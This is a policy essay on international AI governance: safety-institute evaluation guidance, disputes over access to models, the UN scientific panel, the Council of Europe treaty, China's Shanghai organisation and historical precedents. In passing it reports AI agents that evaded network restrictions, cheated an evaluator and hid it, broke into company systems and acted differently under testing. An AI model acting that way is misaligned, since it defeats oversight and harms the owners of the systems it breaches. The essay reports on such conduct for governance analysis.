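Suppose a health service hires a firm to find out how well a model answers questions about medicines. The firm should first write down why it is testing and exactly which ability it wants to measure. It then looks for existing questions that measure that ability and checks their quality and difficulty. A test can't distinguish between the leading models if they all score near the top. It is also of little use if the model saw the questions during training.

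The next step is what the members call capability elicitation, which means adjusting the instructions and settings until the test shows what the model can really do. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak. But if the firm adjusts its prompts on the same questions it uses for the final score, that score will be too high, much as a student would do well after practising on the actual exam paper. The guidance describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

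The remedy is to divide the questions into three groups that don't overlap. With 400 questions, the firm might read a handful closely to see how the model behaves, use about 300 to adjust its prompts, and keep about 100 for the final test. The suggested rule of thumb is 70 to 80 per cent for adjustment and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. The firm should also run each question more than once and record whether the model's safeguards were on. If a language model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of the grades.

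An evaluator should report a range with the score. Canada's institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry, ISED. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 89 per cent. If a second model gets 87 right, the difference could easily be due to the choice of questions.

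Evaluators also need to check for flaws in the test itself. Models sometimes search for the answers online or find solution files left in the test environment. They may also recognise a test and behave differently, the problem that Bengio and colleagues raised. A company that hosts the model may be running a weaker version than the developer released. Reading the full records of failed or odd runs can reveal problems that an average score would hide.

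This is competent advice, and following it would probably improve a new testing firm's work. But besides the tests of agents, the members left out attempts to break safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. These are central to deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats the exclusions in its summary.

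The omission of how to interpret results is particularly odd, since the founding statement named interpretation as an example of what members should work on together. An institute can follow every step and still have no agreed way to decide whether a score of 83 per cent is worrying. Agreeing on that would be harder, because it comes close to agreeing on when a government should object to a release.

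The guidance is voluntary, but it could gain some force through other rules. The members note, for example, that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and evaluators may use the Network's methods to show that theirs meet this requirement. AI agents are the next priority, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

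### What should members share?

In February 2026 the members listed how open to be about testing as one of five questions they had not settled. Openness lets others repeat a test and find mistakes in it, but a published account of how testers broke a model's safeguards can also show readers how to break them.

ISED proposes openness by default. Evaluators would publish the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. They would withhold questions containing dangerous information, details of successful attacks on safeguards, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. They could give sensitive details to the developer, which needs them to fix the problem, and to trusted bodies such as the Network's members.

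There is a strong case for withholding test questions even when they are harmless. CAISSI and the company Scale AI developed a test of 600 chemistry questions that can have both good and bad uses. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, and argued that governments need tests the models have never seen (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). But withholding the questions means outsiders must take more of the result on trust. Sharing them within the Network would reduce this problem, because another institute could repeat the test without making it public.

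However, this is Canada's proposal, not a Network rule, and the American government was moving the other way. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had also told it to take down its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept evaluating models internally. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the instruction to stop publishing may not have covered Chinese models.

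The argument then moved from test results to access to the models. Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September without first giving the British institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

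Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model because "they're American companies". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

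American officials had some reason to want to secure their own systems before foreign partners got access, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first. But that approach makes it hard for the network's members to work as equals. If one member sees the models first and decides when the others may see them, the others can't check its conclusions before release.

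The administration reversed course in October. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models for UK testing* cites a Telegraph report that companies could again give Britain early access to their models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked how long it would last, he said countries relying on someone else's technology "have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

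### Durability and substance

At the end of 2025 the Network looked more durable than its founding statement gave reason to expect. All ten members were still in it, including the United States, whose government had scrapped its predecessor's AI order and disliked the word "safety". The members had met in Vancouver and San Diego that year and agreed on a coordinator. Both leading institutes had also survived a change of government. Its weak point was the American contribution, which had shrunk for much of 2025.

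The Network had little practical effect at that point. Its exercises had taught testers something about languages and agents, but no developer or regulator had visibly acted on them. The joint British and American work had more effect, since the two institutes got access to unreleased models and OpenAI fixed flaws that their staff found. This is stronger evidence for the value of well-staffed national institutes than for the value of linking ten of them.

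Britain promised detailed guidance during 2026, and the Network's members delivered it in July. Four months is too short a time to tell whether evaluators will use it. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, considers the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the summits. She may be right, though partly because the summits produced so few tangible things. In Finlay (2026), *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, she also wants to connect the Network with the UN's scientific panel.

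The American member, CAISSI, is in worse condition than it was a year ago. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By November it still had no permanent leader. ABC News reports, citing two unnamed former officials, that the government had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

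The centre took its newest name after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence' instead of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its mandate has also changed. Under NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards. One of its partners in the Network is the EU's AI Office, whose job includes regulating American technologies. The two are unlikely to agree on what a regulator should do with a bad result, though they can still agree on statistical methods such as how to calculate a confidence interval.

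The Network has added one useful document to its work, while its members' access to frontier models has become less secure. Britain has regained early access, but only for as long as American companies and the White House allow it. Most other members never had regular early access. If the US government blocks early access again, they will have to work with models that are already public, unless the EU uses its legal powers to demand more.

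## Did a treaty or a body open to all states follow?

Both followed, but neither yet gives anyone power over an AI developer. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference that every member state can attend. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has written a treaty that is not yet in force. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up a Chinese-led AI organisation in Shanghai.

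### From an advisory group to a UN resolution

UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced in his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* of June 2020 that he would set up an advisory group on AI. He had still not done so in June 2023, when he told reporters that the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening". That October he appointed 39 experts to a High-level Advisory Body on AI.

The experts published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They had looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none. Their proposals included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year and a fund to help poorer countries use AI. They did not propose an agency with powers to inspect and enforce, though they thought governments might need one if the risks grew.

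World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month, promising to create the panel and the dialogue but leaving the details for later. Diplomats negotiated in New York for several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), and the General Assembly settled the terms on 26 August 2025. The theorists Signé reviews would expect roughly this sequence, in which a burst of attention produces a commitment and the bargaining comes afterwards.

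The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the work of the panel and the dialogue to the non-military domain, so neither body may take up military AI. This restriction became clearer during the talks. In the June 2025 draft, the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact. The July draft also applied them to the work of both bodies, and the final text kept that change.

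### How the panel works

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General invites applications and proposes the members, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

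dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* notes that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Yet together the two countries can hold at most four of the panel's 40 seats. The cap probably deprives the panel of some expertise, but it also gives people from the 118 left-out countries a chance to help decide which evidence counts.

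The panel's main job is to write a yearly summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its members assess existing research. They have no mandate to run their own tests, and the resolution gives them no right to see unreleased models or company records. The resolution also doesn't require governments to approve what the panel writes, which makes its reports more like Bengio's International AI Safety Report than like the climate panel's reports.

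The resolution provides no new money, so the UN supports the panel from existing resources. The General Assembly also encourages governments, foundations and companies to contribute. An AI developer could therefore help pay for a panel that assesses its products. The main safeguard is that the UN must make all contributions public.

### Why the United States voted against it

The UN General Assembly record shows that the resolution passed without a vote in August 2025, when the Trump administration was already in office. No government had asked for a vote. In February 2026, however, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the list of members, which passed 117 to 2.

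The American diplomat, named Lovelace in the Inquirer's report, said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to how the UN had chosen the members, which she called nontransparent.

The first objection doesn't fit the panel very well, because no government cedes any authority to it. An American official could reply that scientific assessments shape laws later, as the climate panel's have, and that a body is easier to resist at the start. That position is coherent, but it would be a reason to oppose almost any international assessment of AI that Americans did not control. The complaint about selection is more reasonable, because Guterres chose a single list from thousands of candidates and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole.

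### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly conference of up to two days, though the advisory body had proposed holding it twice a year. Governments meet there with companies, researchers and campaigners. The two chairs, one from a richer country and one from a poorer one, write a summary, and participants don't have to sign anything.

The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings calls it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. The United States sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. That was a modest delegation for the country with about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

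The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, presented its preliminary report. The panel had released it on 1 July, so its members must have started work well before the July meeting that Chesterman gives as their first. The co-chairs reported that no scientific guarantee exists that AI agents will follow instructions, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. They also linked chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health harm, including deaths. They declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

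Several participants in a Brookings discussion later that month saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others thought the talk there had been too abstract. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that governments have become very good at producing principles but have neglected the institutions that would put them into practice. It also said the meeting had moved somewhat towards practical matters, such as common ways of reporting AI incidents.

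### The panel's first brief

In the summer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work. An incident at OpenAI changed the order, and on 21 September the panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about AI agents that OpenAI had been training and testing for cybersecurity work.

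Between May and July 2026, those agents got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security would be enough if the first lesson were the only one, but if the second is also right, a more capable agent might plan around that security. The panel does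 not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and adds that this uncertainty is no reason to assume that people will stay in control.

The brief is the best sign so far that the panel can be useful. Its members changed their plans and published about two months after the events. But they had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed and on METR's independent investigation, and would have had very little to assess if the companies had said nothing. They point out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. They describe how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with similar problems, but offer these methods as options because their mandate doesn't allow them to prescribe one.

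### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty circulated a first draft in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Its members came from all 46 Council countries, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

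Countries that join must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must also have ways to assess risks, oversee the systems and give people a remedy. If a welfare office uses a program to decide claims, for example, a rejected applicant should be able to get enough information to challenge the decision.

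The rules for other companies are looser. Under the Council of Europe draft of Article 3, a government must "address risks and impacts" from private companies' AI in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It then declares whether it will apply the treaty's main duties to these companies or take other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that Norway and the EU chose to apply the duties, while Ukraine chose other measures.

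The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to work that protects national security, provided that the work respects international law and democratic institutions. Research and development is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption matters most for frontier AI because some of the dangers arise before release. The OpenAI agents in the panel's brief, for example, were still in training and evaluation. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's servers brings such testing back under the treaty, but the drafters probably did not have that case in mind.

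SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the treaty's exemptions as concessions usually needed to satisfy many nations. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also attributes the way the treaty covers public authorities and companies to the setting in which states negotiated it.

By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the treaty. Five of the countries are outside Europe: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty will come into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At least four countries still have to ratify, and at least three of them must be members because the EU is not one.

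Even the one ratification changes little, because the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which already binds them.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. No country had formally announced that it would join before 29 signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, but no Western government. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) also lists Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and reports that Guterres attended the ceremony.

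Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty, which would put the organisation at the highest level of formality, above anything the G7 or the summits have produced. It is unclear what the organisation will do. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists aims such as promoting cooperation and ensuring that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction, but it mentions no inspections or duties for developers. The notice from the state news agency Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), is one sentence long.

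Speakers at the Brookings discussion said the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that few African countries were taking part. But Reuters counted ten African signatories, which is more than a few. Those governments may have good reasons to join. It is so far unclear what the American alternative offers, and Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to build their own AI capability, though a founding agreement can't show whether China will deliver that help.

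### Which of them needed the capability shock?

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) credits ChatGPT's release with prompting AI initiatives in most multilateral organisations. The convention is an exception because it was already being drafted by then. It has no separate rules for the most capable models.

The UN advisory body fits their claim better. Guterres had wanted such a group since 2020 and got it only after the events of early 2023, much as Britain revived a summit proposal that had gone nowhere since 2018. The panel came from the advisory body's report, so the same events very probably led to its creation, or at least affected its timing. I'm less sure about the Dialogue. The UN holds many conferences, and the Compact was coming anyway, so a yearly meeting on digital policy that included AI seems likely even without ChatGPT.

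ChatGPT's release is only remotely connected to the AI organisation that China proposed in 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. In October 2023, during the wave of activity after the release, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. Rivalry with the United States better explains why China later proposed an organisation of its own than ChatGPT's release does. Brookings describes the project as an attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

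### Did wider membership mean weaker duties?

Kerry and colleagues predicted in early 2025 that the more countries an arrangement included, the less they would agree on. The main texts and bodies compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal duties | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | The G7, with 57 countries in its Friends Group | None | Developers judge how far many actions apply |
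| Council of Europe convention | 20 countries and the EU have signed | Binding once in force | Loose rules for companies; defence and most research exempt |
| China's organisation | 29 countries have signed | A founding treaty, with no known duties for developers | No Western members |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | None | No military AI; the panel cannot prescribe policy |

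The prediction holds for the convention. Its drafters needed both the EU, which was writing strict rules for companies, and the United States, which had no such law, so they let each government choose how to deal with private developers. A treaty among EU members alone could have been much stricter, like the AI Act, which has fines and a regulator.

The prediction fits the UN less well, because the G7 and the Bletchley summits had no binding duties to give up. The subject did change as membership widened. The organisers of the Geneva meeting received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A ministry in a country with few data centres has good reason to care more about getting AI than about restraining it, so a forum of 193 governments will probably spend much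 of its time on access.

The panel is an exception. Its members come from every region, yet they have written more bluntly about losing control of AI than the governments did at Bletchley, because governments did not have to agree on the panel's wording. Wide membership seems to weaken texts that diplomats negotiate much more than texts that independent experts write. But the experts can only describe a problem, and diplomats would have to negotiate any duty to fix it.

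### Durability and substance

By the end of 2025, none of these arrangements had done enough to pass either test. The UN panel had a mandate but no members. The Dialogue had held a launch event in New York but no regular session. None of the convention's eighteen signatories had ratified it. No other country had publicly joined China's proposal.

The panel now has the best record of the four. It has kept working despite the American vote and published a report and a brief in its first year. But Guterres, its main sponsor, leaves office at the end of 2026, and the General Assembly may decide the future of both the panel and the Dialogue in the session that opens in September 2027. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. However, the resolution provides for a meeting every year, although it fixes the venues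 for only the first two. Panel members' terms run until early 2029, so ending the panel at the General Assembly's review would cut their terms short.

The panel has produced findings but so far no visible change in what developers or governments do. Guterres welcomed the brief on the same day he urged states to explore a new AI institution, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026). He also asked experts from the leading AI companies and the safety institutes to engage with the panel, which has no power to require them to.

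The convention could come into force within months if four more countries ratify it, for example Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Ukraine. With those four, it would be the first binding international treaty on AI, but it would not cover any leading frontier developer that EU law doesn't already cover.

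## Would a disaster have produced stronger bodies?

A disaster might have produced stronger AI bodies, but history supports that idea less than people often assume. Governments had a binding treaty in force within six months of the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, but the committee that central bankers set up after several bank failures in 1974 has never made decisions with legal force. Many other disasters led to no international body.

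### Why harm might matter

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that it would take a crisis to produce strong international AI bodies. In their account, the most important governments each have a reason to refuse such bodies, so the obstacle is not a lack of foresight. The United States can regulate its own developers whenever it likes, so it gains little from a treaty that limits them. China will not accept inspections that let outsiders see confidential model weights and training methods. Many other countries care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it.

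A crisis could change this by making inaction more damaging. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and opponents would find it harder to hold out. ChatGPT's release led many politicians to think AI mattered, but it created no such pressure. A government that refused binding rules in 2023 faced no obvious consequences.

Wilkinson and colleagues don't think just any crisis would produce stronger bodies. They compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19, and conclude that the response to the financial crisis succeeded for four reasons. The crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts broadly agreed on how the damage spread, the relevant institutions already existed, and central banks and finance ministries had the authority to act fast.

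Campaigners saw a policy window open when ChatGPT came out, but Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that it was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". The window opened before most of the dangerous capabilities existed, so campaigners were asking for rules against future harm. Such rules burden developers immediately, for example with new paperwork, while their benefits come later and are hard to see because nobody can point to an attack that the rules prevented.

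Campaigners also had to describe frightening scenarios to win support, and they lost credibility when these didn't happen when expected. Leicht's example is AI-designed pathogens, which some decision-makers came to see as more urgent than the evidence at the time justified. Meanwhile, opponents got organised. Leicht thinks campaigners should have put more effort into the safety institutes, which attracted little opposition, and built up their standing for the next opportunity.

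His argument fits what governments did after 2022, when they readily agreed to study and test models but mostly avoided imposing duties on developers. Some of his pessimism now looks overdone. California passed SB 53 a year after its more ambitious bill, SB 1047, failed, and the American institute outlasted the executive order that gave it its first tasks. The early warnings may have been premature rather than wrong, because according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, leading models have since proved able to increase the number of people who can develop dangerous pathogens.

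### How long earlier institutions took

If harm makes governments act, binding rules should come sooner after disasters than after other triggers. The table shows the time from each trigger to the first new body and to the first binding international rule, to the nearest month. A treaty is not binding until it comes into force, so the third column counts to that date, with the time to adoption in brackets.

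| Trigger | Months to first new body | Months to first binding rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herstatt Bank fails, June 1974 | 6 (Basel Committee) | None; a voluntary capital standard after 169 | None |
| Chernobyl explosion, April 1986 | None; the IAEA existed | 6 (5) | Treaty: states must report accidents |
| Global alert over SARS, March 2003 | None; the World Health Organization existed | 51 (26) | Binding on members that don't opt out |
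| Wartime growth of aviation | No single starting date | No single starting date | Chicago Convention, a treaty |
| Eisenhower proposes an atomic agency, December 1953 | 44 (IAEA) | 44 (34) | Treaty |
| Chemists warn about the ozone layer, June 1974 | None; the UN Environment Programme existed | 171 (129) | Vienna Convention, a treaty with no limits on chemicals |
| Scientists report the ozone hole, May 1985 | None; the same programme | 44 (28) | Montreal Protocol, a treaty with limits |
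| Climate scientists meet at Villach, October 1985 | 37 (climate panel) | 101 (79) | Panel: none. The 1992 climate convention is a treaty |

These figures depend heavily on the starting date chosen, especially where no disaster happened. The AI bodies are easier to date because all their intervals start on 30 November 2022.

| AI body or text | Months from ChatGPT's release | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
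| Hiroshima AI Process | 6 | None |
| Bletchley summit and the British institute | 11 | None |
| Council of Europe convention opens for signature | 21 | Binding once in force |
| The Network | 24 | None |
| UN resolution creating the scientific panel | 33 | None; the panel gives advice |

The G7 began the Hiroshima Process as quickly after ChatGPT's release as central bankers set up the Basel Committee after the Herstatt bank failed. Governments had taken much longer to found the IAEA and the IPCC.

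No international AI treaty was in force in late October 2026, 47 months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's AI Act took effect after 20 months and binds companies, but the EU can make law for its members, which the G7 and the UN General Assembly cannot. A 47-month wait is much longer than the one after Chernobyl but similar to those in the other cases, since the rules adopted after SARS took 51 months to come into force and the Montreal Protocol took 44. Governments had agreed those rules well before month 47, whereas they have adopted only one AI treaty, which they were already drafting before ChatGPT.

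With so few cases, an average would mean little. The individual histories explain more.

### Cases usually described as free of disaster

The IAEA is the most disputed of these. Chesterman credits it to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and counting from August 1945 would raise the interval from 44 months to 144. But the bombings first led to a different body, which failed. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose international controls. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on a plan, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

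In December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower proposed the agency that became the IAEA. The Soviet test looks more like a capability shock than a disaster. But people knew what such a device could do because of Hiroshima, so a disaster does seem to have contributed to the IAEA, though it wasn't enough on its own to produce the agency.

Ozone is a clearer case, at least at first. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. They were responding to a danger that chemists had predicted from theory in 1974, but they promised only to cooperate and do research. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

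The ozone hole probably made limits on ozone-depleting chemicals easier to agree, but it didn't start the negotiations. Governments at Vienna had already asked for talks on a protocol, with a view to adopting it in 1987, before the hole's discovery was published. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, also came round to international limits in 1986. Someone who thinks disasters are necessary could still treat the hole as one, since the weak agreement came before it and the strong one after.

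Officials began planning the climate panel in 1987, a year before the summer heat and drought in the United States that people sometimes link to it. The weather therefore can't have been the original cause. The panel has no power over anyone, and the climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions.

In aviation, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944, and it came into force in April 1947. No crash had prompted it. The Second World War had vastly increased the number of aircraft, trained pilots and long runways, and governments expected airlines to start using them. The war mattered for aviation mainly because of what aircraft could now do, although one could call the war itself the disaster. Of the older cases, this is probably the most like a response to capability. The convention produced a treaty organisation that still sets the world's aviation standards,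 but governments needed those standards for flights to cross borders at all, whereas they could use ChatGPT without agreeing on anything.

### The Basel Committee's influence without legal force

On 26 June 1974, German supervisors closed Herstatt, a small private bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trading. German banks had finished business for the day, but New York was still open. Bank Underground's *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* (2015) explains that several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks and did not get the dollars it owed them. Bankers still call this danger "Herstatt risk".

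At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich economies set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* names the failure of Herstatt, a small West German bank, as the most notable of the disturbances behind it. The usual account overstates Herstatt's role, however. *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) refers instead to a series of failures in Germany, Britain and the United States, and to the wider difficulties that followed the collapse of fixed exchange rates.

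The Committee began modestly, issuing principles in 1975 on which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches. It did not agree on a capital standard until July 1988, fourteen years after Herstatt. The standard required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. The BIS traces this work to the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, so a second disaster contributed to it. Reducing Herstatt risk took about three decades. Little else changed in Germany, where Herstatt had failed, according to *Banking Supervision and Deposit Insurance in Germany, 1974-84*.

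None of this was binding international law. BIS's *Basel Committee Charter* states that the Committee's "decisions do not have legal force". But nearly every country with internationally active banks introduced the 1988 standard, and in 1993 the Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's main international banks were meeting it.

Drach's study of the members suggests how this worked. They were senior supervisors with authority at home, so they could agree on a rule in Basel and then help impose it on their own banks. Britain and the United States also put pressure on the others by announcing a joint capital proposal in January 1987. Since 2012 the Committee has published regular reports on whether its members have adopted its standards, and has sent reviewers to check.

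A lack of legal force therefore doesn't mean the AI bodies will fail. But Basel had an advantage over them, because its members could already give orders to banks. Most members of the Network can't give orders to AI companies, though the EU's AI Office clearly can. The OECD doesn't even check whether companies' answers in their Hiroshima reports are true.

### Treaties came fastest where an agency already existed

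On 26 September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 current parties to the first.

The negotiators could draw on the IAEA's staff of nuclear experts and lawyers, and both the Soviet Union and the United States were members of the agency. In 1984 and 1985, the IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents that cross borders. Chernobyl led governments to turn these guidelines into obligations. The drafters also made it easy for the notification treaty to come into force by requiring the consent of only three states, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications.

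Governments accepted only a narrow duty after the Chernobyl explosion. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could spread radioactive material to another country, but it doesn't set rules for running reactors safely. Governments adopted a separate convention on reactor safety in 1994, eight years after the explosion, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties.

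SARS also gave urgency to work that was already under way. The World Health Organization had been slowly revising its rules on disease outbreaks since 1995, and member states adopted the revised rules in May 2005. Even the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the financial crisis, was an enlarged version of an existing forum. Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude from their own cases that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones.

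In early 2023 AI had nothing like the IAEA. The OECD and UNESCO had AI principles, but neither had inspectors or a draft treaty on reporting AI accidents. After a disaster that spring, governments would have had to choose a forum and find experts before they could negotiate. The bodies that followed ChatGPT have partly filled that gap. The Hiroshima code, for example, already recommends that developers share information about incidents, much as the IAEA's guidelines recommended before 1986 that states report accidents. But China is outside the Hiroshima Process and the Network, whereas the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA before Chernobyl.

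### Disasters that left no institution behind

Lists of disaster-born bodies have a selection problem because they are compiled by working back from existing institutions, which leaves out disasters that produced none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 of the world's 20 strong international bodies followed a disaster, and that there were 400 disasters of similar size. Only 4 per cent of those disasters would have produced a strong body. Judging whether 4 per cent is high would also require the rate for comparable periods without a disaster.

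The real numbers are hard to find, because nobody keeps a register of institutions that failed to appear. Examples are easy to find, though, even within the nuclear industry:

- The Windscale reactor fire in Britain in 1957 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to no new treaty.
- The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a voluntary action plan.

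A gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, but no international inspectorate for such plants followed.

COVID-19 is the strongest evidence against the idea that harm produces strong institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Governments adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the World Health Organization declared an emergency, and much of the agreement's important guidance was still missing or non-binding. Countries had argued about the virus's origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

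WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain strengthened its own arrangements for cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

Wilkinson and colleagues avoid the worst form of the selection problem by including COVID-19 and WannaCry. Three cases are still too few to establish their four conditions, and the condition about equal harm looks doubtful. It describes the financial crisis well, but binding rules also followed Chernobyl and SARS, which harmed some countries much more than others. Chernobyl's fallout landed mainly on the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe, with very little reaching the United States, and SARS mostly struck East Asia and Canada.

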